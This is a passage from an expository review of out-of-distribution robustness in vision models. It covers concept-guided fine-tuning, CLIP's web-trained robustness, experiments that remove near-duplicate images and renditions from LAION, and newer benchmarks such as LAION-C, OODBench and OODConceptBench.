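Some recent work starts from a finished network and adjusts where it looks. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, took ViT-B, a vision transformer, and fine-tuned it on 1,500 ImageNet images, three from each of 500 classes. A language model first listed visible features of each class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and a segmentation tool marked those features in the photographs. The researchers then computed a *relevance map*, which gives each patch $p$ of the image a value $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the network's answer. If $S$ is the set of marked patches and $\bar{S}$ is the rest, the fine-tuning minimises

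$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

together with a term that keeps the network close to its original predictions. The first sum rewards relying on the marked features, and the second penalises relying on anything else.

| ViT-B | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
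| After fine-tuning | 82.6% | 42.3% | 36.7% |

The gain on ObjectNet was more than twice the gain on ImageNet-R. Elisha and colleagues expected this, because drawings and other renditions often have plain backgrounds and leave the network less to unlearn. On ObjectNet, the 500 classes left out of the fine-tuning gained nearly as much as the others, which suggests that the fine-tuning changed what the network relies on in general.

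The paper's ablations complicate the explanation. Without the term that penalises the background, ViT-B still reached 41.7% on ObjectNet, so that term contributed little there, although it mattered a good deal on ImageNet-A. Rewarding the network for using the object's features may already reduce its reliance on the background. The absolute scores are also less certain than the gains, since the paper's main results table lists the fine-tuned ViT-B about 12 points higher on both tests. Although the training photographs all come from ImageNet, the language model and the segmentation tool were trained on far more than ImageNet.

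*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026) describes a related method that adds a training penalty to keep the evidence behind a network's answer consistent when an image is moved, rotated or rescaled. A ViT-B trained this way reached 40.9% on ObjectNet, 1.75 points above the best competing method. Two competing methods improved results on some, but not all, of the paper's five out-of-distribution tests.

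### Where the two benchmarks rank methods differently

Larger standard networks score higher on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The two sets of scores diverge most with augmentation. Among the ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored highest on ImageNet-R but did no better on ObjectNet than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Moderate adversarial training also tends to help on ImageNet-R, but in the tests by Taori and colleagues, resistance to adversarial changes correlated slightly negatively with effective robustness on ObjectNet ($r = -0.19$).

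Concept-guided fine-tuning raises accuracy more on ObjectNet (7.2 points) than on ImageNet-R (2.9 points), the reverse of DeepAugment. The two methods rank in opposite order on the two tests. The comparison is rough, because concept-guided fine-tuning starts from a trained transformer, while DeepAugment trains a convolutional network from scratch. A fair ranking would need both methods applied to the same network and scored on both tests, with the ImageNet accuracy of each version reported.

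## Models trained on web data and whether the tests are still out-of-distribution

Hendrycks and colleagues measured their lowest ImageNet-R error on a network pretrained on Instagram pictures. Pretraining on about a billion of these pictures cut the error of the largest ResNeXt-101 from 57.5% to 24.2%, while DeepAugment with AugMix cut it only to 47.9%. They report the improvement from pretraining as 37.5%, although 57.5% and 24.2% differ by 33.3 points. Error on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes also fell, from 6.2% to 4.1%, so the robustness gap, the difference between the two errors, shrank from 51.3 to 20.1 points.

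Hendrycks and colleagues did not count the Instagram-trained network's gain on ImageNet-R as better generalisation, because Instagram has many renditions. They could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network without examining its training images. By contrast, they found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has few renditions, hardly helped.

The contrast is suggestive, but the Instagram set is also a hundred times larger than ImageNet-21K. Pretraining on it also helped on tests without renditions, raising the ResNeXt's accuracy from 10.2% to 45.4% on ImageNet-A, which consists of ordinary photographs. Some of the gain on drawings and toys may therefore have come from better object recognition in general rather than from seeing renditions in training. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed training data they could inspect and edit.

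### CLIP and zero-shot classification

OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, learned from 400 million images found on the web together with their captions, and not from a fixed list of classes. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, it consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text, and both lists are scaled to length one. In each training step, CLIP receives $N$ images and their $N$ captions and learns to match them. If $u_n$ is the list for image $n$ and $v_n$ the list for its caption, training minimises

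$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_n\cdot v_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{u_n\cdot v_m/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_n\cdot v_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{u_m\cdot v_n/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The number $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts.

To classify images with CLIP, a researcher writes a sentence such as "a photo of a lighthouse" for every class and lets the text network turn each sentence into a list $w_k$. The probability of class $k$ for an image with list $u$ is

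$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{u\cdot w_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u\cdot w_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the lighthouse sentence and 0.27 to the castle sentence. The odds of "lighthouse" over "castle" are then $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1. Classifying pictures this way is called *zero-shot* classification, because the model was not trained on labelled images for the task. For ImageNet-R the researcher supplies only the 200 class names, which has the same effect as masking the other 800 outputs of an ImageNet network.

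CLIP scored 76.2% zero-shot on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). Researchers who retrain CLIP from scratch often use ViT-B/32, a smaller and less accurate version that takes several days to train on eight GPUs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the ViT-B/32 model's scores beside those of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101.

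| Model | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI, 2021) | 400 million web images with captions | 63.4% | 69.2% | 44.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (open version) | LAION-400M | 62.9% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million images | 77.2% | 39.8% | 36.6% |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, so it is fairer to compare models within a column than to compare one model's scores across columns. OpenAI's small CLIP is 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 29 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 7.5 points more accurate on ObjectNet.

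A rough calculation can compare CLIP with ResNet-101 at the same ImageNet accuracy. If accuracy on each test follows a line of slope 1 on the logit scale through ResNet-101's scores, an ImageNet-trained model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 63.4% should score about 25% on ImageNet-R and 23% on ObjectNet. CLIP scores about 44 points higher than that on ImageNet-R and 21 points higher on ObjectNet. The slope is an assumption, but a real network supports the estimate for ImageNet-R. Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 63.9%, nearly the same as CLIP's, but it scored 38.9% on ImageNet-R, 30 points below CLIP, even though adversarial training tends to raise effective robustness there.

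Part of CLIP's lead comes from measuring it relative to ImageNet accuracy, which is an in-distribution score for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. ImageNet's training set also contains near copies of 2.7% of the validation images, compared with 0.14% for LAION-400M, so the validation score slightly favours networks trained on ImageNet. Neither effect is large enough to explain a 44-point lead.

### Why web-trained models do better

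CLIP differs from an ImageNet network in the number and kind of training images, the use of captions, and the training objective. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues (2022) found that the make-up of the training data causes CLIP's robustness, while the number of images, the captions and the objective contribute little. Models that learned from the same images had similar effective robustness whether they trained on labels, on captions, or without supervision before fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues had likewise found that shrinking ImageNet's training set did not move networks off the ImageNetV2 trend line.

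Fang and colleagues did not identify the property of web data that produces the robustness. A wide variety of ordinary photographs may teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the training data may contain many drawings. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that training on a mix of two sources gives robustness between that of each source alone, which is compatible with both explanations. In two later experiments with a shared first author, researchers deleted images from LAION-400M and retrained CLIP to try to distinguish the two explanations.

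### Removing close matches to the test images

The most obvious worry about web data is *sample contamination*, where the training data contains the test images or near copies of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M for near copies of images from six test sets. They found matches for 297 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, 1,553 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and none of the 18,574 photographs in ObjectNet. Even if CLIP recognised all 297 ImageNet-R images only because it had seen copies, this would have raised its score on that test by at most one percentage point.

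Images that resemble a test image without being copies could matter more. The team measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings in another CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION-400M, but 35% of those without a close match. But common subjects probably have more look-alikes online and are also easier to recognise, so the correlation alone does not show that the look-alikes helped.

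The researchers therefore deleted the look-alikes. For every test image $t$ they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set $D$,

$$s^*(t) = \max_{x \in D} s(t, x),$$

and removed every LAION image whose similarity to $t$ was higher than $s^*(t)$. After that, no LAION image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own nearest photograph. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs to it so that both datasets had the same nearest match to each test image. They then trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each reduced dataset.

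| Test set whose close matches were removed | Images removed | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| All six | 12.4 million | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test by only 3.4 points. Removing the close matches to ObjectNet lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 0.3 points. That drop is well within the noise, since ObjectNet accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 45.3% across all the runs and rose when the team removed images unrelated to ObjectNet.

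Deleting training images that resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered the ImageNet-R score as much as deleting those that resembled ImageNet-R itself. The researchers attributed this to an overlap in style between the two test sets. The sets also share some drawings.

The group concluded that close matches between training and test images cannot be the main reason for CLIP's performance. Their strongest example is a CLIP model trained without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch. It scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches, whereas an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches.

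The researchers acknowledged that their procedure removes only the training images most similar to the test images. If a test image shows a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of other animals and objects, as well as images that fall just short of the cutoff. For ImageNet-R, LAION-200M still held 7.4 million images with more than 90% of the similarity needed for deletion, about sixty times as many such images as ImageNet's training set. CLIP was therefore still trained on millions of renditions. The researchers said they had not measured true out-of-distribution performance, because that would have required a reliable way to label every picture as a rendition or not.

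### Removing renditions altogether

In a follow-up study first released in 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built such a labelling system to detect *domain contamination*, which occurs when the training data contains images in the same style as the test images, even if they show different things.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they preserved fine texture. The team used 13,000 to train classifiers, 3,000 to choose between them and 3,000 for a final test. Two more people relabelled the final 3,000, and the majority vote agreed with the original labels on 93% of them.

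The researchers settled on two classifiers, one to find natural photographs and one to find renditions. The first is a CLIP image network fine-tuned with a new last layer that chooses among the three labels. The second estimates how much more probable a picture is in one group of images than in another. The researchers set both thresholds so that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted were correct. This kept the selected sets clean but discarded many usable images. The first classifier accepted only 41% of the natural validation images, and the second only 35% of the renditions. Images on which the two classifiers disagreed were treated as ambiguous.

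Of the 200 million images in LAION-200M, the classifiers labeled 57 million as natural photographs, which make up LAION-Natural, and 16 million as renditions. The other 127 million were not used. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M is therefore renditions, and the estimate is 13.9% with the classifiers' ordinary thresholds. The same two estimates for ImageNet's training set are 0.4% and 1.2%.

The team then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural, on a random 57 million images from LAION-200M, and on a third set of the same size in which 13 million renditions replaced 13 million of the natural photographs.

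| Training set (57 million images each) | Average accuracy on natural-photograph tests | Average accuracy on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The natural-photograph average covers ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, the ImageNet validation set and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings in 345 classes. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles, which include quick doodles. Neither column is a score on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet alone. In a separate plot for ImageNet-R, the model trained on LAION-Natural was much closer in effective robustness to ImageNet-trained networks than the model trained on renditions was.

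Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost almost half its accuracy on the rendition tests but less than a percentage point on photographs. The pattern held from 4 million to 57 million training images. Models trained on natural photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of ordinary CLIP models of the same size on most rendition tests, after the team removed doubtful images from those tests.

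Filtering by style could also have changed the mix of subjects in the training data, which the researchers did not control. If that had caused the loss, scores on photographs should have fallen too. The swap also counts against this explanation, because 13 million renditions were enough to bring the rendition score back to the level reached with ordinary web data. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, and it is less clear how much their absence contributed to the loss.

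A model trained only on photographs still learns something useful for drawings, as its score of 22.0% is well above chance. When renditions were added to sets of natural photographs, models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. But adding a relatively small number of renditions improved scores on these tests more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

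The researchers also checked whether the few renditions in ImageNet's training set help networks trained on it. They removed every image that did not look clearly natural, which left about a million, and trained ResNet-50s on the rest. These networks did not differ significantly on any test from ResNet-50s trained on random ImageNet subsets of the same size, so the few renditions in the training data can be ignored for ImageNet-trained networks.

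### Natural photographs inside ImageNet-R

A test set meant for renditions can also contain natural photographs. The researchers ran the classifiers with ordinary thresholds on all 30,000 ImageNet-R images and got 64.4% renditions, 25.8% ambiguous and 9.75% natural. The annotator, labeling by hand, judged only 22 of 1,000 images to be natural. Sampling error could move that share to between about 1% and 3%, but not near 10%.

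The hand labels are a better guide than the natural-photograph classifier to how much of ImageNet-R is natural images. The classifier correctly labels only 75% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, against 91% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. Its mistakes probably include sculptures and toys, which have a lot of surface detail. The claim by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that more than 5% of ImageNet-R is natural images therefore relies on a classifier that overestimates that share.

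The share of natural photographs affects how to read an ImageNet-R score. ResNet-50 recognises 92.1% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes and 36.1% of ImageNet-R. If 2.2% of ImageNet-R were ordinary photographs, and ResNet-50 recognised them as easily as ImageNet's, its accuracy on the rest would be

$$\frac{36.1 - 0.022 \times 92.1}{0.978} \approx 34.8\%.$$

If 9.75% of the images are stray photographs, the share found using classifiers, ResNet-50's score without them would be about 30%. Stray photographs therefore raise its score by about a point, and by at most six points.

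To remove this effect, the researchers made cleaned versions of the tests, keeping only images that the strict classifiers accepted. ImageNet-R shrank from 30,000 images to 15,847 but kept all 200 classes. On the rendition tests, cleaning lowered the average accuracy of the model trained on LAION-Natural from 22.0% to 17.8%, but lowered that of the model trained on a random web sample by only about one point. The cleaned tests are therefore harder mainly for a model that has never trained on renditions, because some of its correct answers on the original tests came from pictures that look partly like photographs.

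### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The 2023 study concluded that CLIP's performance does not come mainly from resemblance between training and test images, while the 2024 study calls the same performance an "illusion of OOD generalization". Their measurements are consistent because the two experiments deleted different things.

If a test picture shows an origami crab, the 2023 procedure deletes the LAION images that most resemble it, such as other origami crabs, but leaves origami swans, painted crabs and photographs of crabs. A model could still learn what folded paper looks like from the swans and what a crab looks like from the photographs. The 2024 procedure also deletes the origami swans and painted crabs. When the researchers applied their new classifiers to the dataset with all close matches removed, they found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than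 11 million, were renditions, compared with 7.9% before the removal.

Together, the two experiments show that CLIP needs to have seen renditions, but not pictures close to the test images. Whether this counts as generalisation depends on the question. A model that recognises drawings it has never seen is good enough for software that sorts a museum's drawings. But a web-trained model's ImageNet-R score is not evidence either way on whether a network can cope with a kind of image absent from its training. The 2023 study left open whether CLIP really combines a familiar style with a familiar object. Its experiment can't settle this, because less similar pictures of the same object in the same style may have remained in the training data.

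The word "illusion" is also a little too strong. The texture rule counts high-quality computer renders and other pictures with fine surface detail as natural, so LAION-Natural may still include some made objects like those in ImageNet-R. The model trained on it was also small by current standards. The researchers argue that the result should hold at larger scales because it barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images, but this extrapolates to datasets many times larger.

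### Is ObjectNet still out-of-distribution?

ObjectNet remains a better out-of-distribution test than ImageNet-R for models trained on web data. LAION-400M contains no near copies of ObjectNet's photographs, which are about as far from their nearest matches in LAION-400M as from those in ImageNet. The 2023 team therefore had to prune only 266,000 images for ObjectNet, against 5.7 million for ImageNet-R. ObjectNet's makers took new photographs instead of collecting existing ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

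Neither experiment, however, tested ObjectNet for domain contamination. LAION-Natural can still include web photographs of overturned chairs. ObjectNet's red border and its ban on training guard against training on copies of its own images, but not on similar photographs from the web. People seldom post such photographs, but if one in a thousand images in LAION-400M showed an object in an odd pose, the dataset would contain 400,000 of them.

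An experiment like LAION-Natural for ObjectNet would need a classifier that recognises unusual poses, viewpoints and rooms across hundreds of millions of images, which is much harder than recognising drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected their method to work for other kinds of shift, but also expected some shifts to be difficult to define. Until someone runs such an experiment, the reason for CLIP's lead on ObjectNet remains unknown. It could be that CLIP saw enough odd poses, or that the ordinary photographs in its training data were so varied.

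By the rough calculation above, CLIP's advantage over an ImageNet model of equal accuracy is twice as large on ImageNet-R as on ObjectNet. This fits the difference between the two tests, since web data contain millions of examples relevant to ImageNet-R.

### Tests designed for web-trained models

Li and colleagues report that recent models' scores on tests from the ImageNet era are levelling off near the top, so the tests separate good models less clearly. The scores of nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion images, had a standard deviation of about 10 points on such tests. A model that does well on these tests may have generalised, or it may have trained on the same kind of image.

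Three newer tests try to restore the distinction, and each defines "out-of-distribution" differently. Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that are too artificial to be common online. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for objects that models have probably learned poorly. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced OODConceptBench, which defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each model.

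| Test | What counts as out-of-distribution | Images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-C (2025) | A distortion unlikely to occur in web data | Over 130,000 altered ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes | The best models match or beat the best people |
| OODBench (2026) | An object incidental to the scene or in an unusual form | Everyday and street scenes, about 40,000 yes-or-no items | GPT-4o falls from 92.0% to 65.1% on the hard set |
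| OODConceptBench (2026) | A concept that the given model does not match to its picture strongly enough | 30,752 web and generated images, 14,285 of them in a hard subset | The best of 37 models recognises 59.6% of the hard subset |

**LAION-C** replaces ImageNet-C and keeps its design of several distortions, each at five strengths. Its six distortions rebuild the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, cover it with stickers, shift and discolour strips of it, break it into bent vertical lines, overlay geometric shapes, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern.

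Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C images are far from web data. Pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions are easy to find in LAION. Models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and variation of features in two image collections, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The models' worse performance is the weakest evidence of the three, because images can be hard to classify for reasons other than being unfamiliar. The distance is more direct evidence, although it depends on the CLIP network that computes the features.

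Nineteen people in a laboratory saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. The best of 58 vision models beat the best person on the stickers, the shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, people and the best models were close, and people did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. To check that the images still contained enough information to identify the objects, the researchers fine-tuned one large model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics.

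A model that recognises objects despite mosaics or stickers, without having trained on such distortions, has generalised beyond its training data. For models trained on web data, an ImageNet-R score can no longer show this. However, mosaics and stickers are synthetic shifts that test whether a model can recognise objects despite interference. ImageNet-R tests whether it recognises an origami crab, and ObjectNet tests whether it recognises an overturned chair.

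**OODBench** uses photographs from four existing datasets of everyday scenes and city streets. Lin and colleagues wanted a definition that works when nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on. They reasoned that a model learns mostly about the main subject of a picture, so objects at the margins or in unusual forms are likely to be poorly learned. To find such objects, they used scores from models trained to match images with text. For a model that has learned perfectly, the score $f$ of image $x$ and caption $c$ is

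$$f(x,c) = \tau \log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} + b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ depends only on the image. A low score then means that the image and the caption go together in the training data little more often than chance, or less often. The researchers flagged an object if its score was very low or if another label scored higher. If both CLIP and BLIP-2, another image–text model, flagged the object, it went into the hard set, and if only one did, into the simple set. People then checked samples of the result.

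Each test item pairs a question about whether the image contains a given object with its reverse, so a model gains nothing by always answering yes. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary items correctly, 73.4% of the simple set and 65.1% of the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. The other nine models also did much worse on the hard set than on ordinary items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised some scores on the hard set, including Gemini's from 63.5% to 73.5%, and lowered others.

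OODBench shares a problem with ImageNet-A, since its images were chosen partly with models. Real models do not match the ideal in the formula, so a low score may reflect an error by CLIP rather than a gap in the training data. Lin and colleagues tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, the number at which the tested models generally did worst. They took the low accuracy as a sign that the images were further from the training data. They also estimated that for 49 of 50 open models, no more than 5% of a comparable set of images and labels had a match in the training data. That supports the claim that the specific combinations are rare, but the objects themselves are common. A small cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph, for example, may be a familiar object that is hard to notice.

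**OODConceptBench** defines out-of-distribution separately for each model. Luo and colleagues listed 560 short phrases in seven categories, such as recent things, fictional things, cultural objects and unusual viewpoints, and paired each phrase with images from web searches or image generators. An image-phrase pair $(x, a)$ counts as recognised by model $m$ if the similarity $s_m(x,a)$ between the image and the phrase exceeds that model's threshold $\tau_m$, and as out-of-distribution for that model otherwise.

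The threshold $\tau_m$ comes from 2,000 unrelated pictures, including handwritten digits and photographs of pets. The researchers recorded each picture's highest similarity to any of the test phrases and set $\tau_m$ at about the 95th percentile of these values. This makes models with different similarity scales comparable. The rule also differs from ordinary classification because a model could rank the right phrase first and still fall below its threshold.

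Newer models did not always do better. The four versions of Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) averaged 52.4% on the hard subset, compared with 44.9% for the original SigLIP (2023), but EVA02-L/14, a larger model from 2023, scored highest at 59.6%. Averages by category ranged from 24.6% for fine-grained and textured things to 68.9% for synthetic and fictional ones.

The comparison with the oldest models is less reliable than it looks, because Luo and colleagues chose the hard subset with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. They kept only pairs to which it gave a similarity below 0.3031. Its recognition threshold is 0.2949, so it could recognise only pairs in the narrow range between the two numbers. It recognised 15.0% of the hard subset and 60.5% of the full set. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP and probably share some of ViT-B/32's weaknesses. They averaged 22.8% on the hard subset, compared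 with 48.4% for the models from 2022. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers picked the images. The gap is smaller on the full set, which they filtered without regard to how well the model matched an image to its phrase. There the averages were 61.6% and 73.6%.
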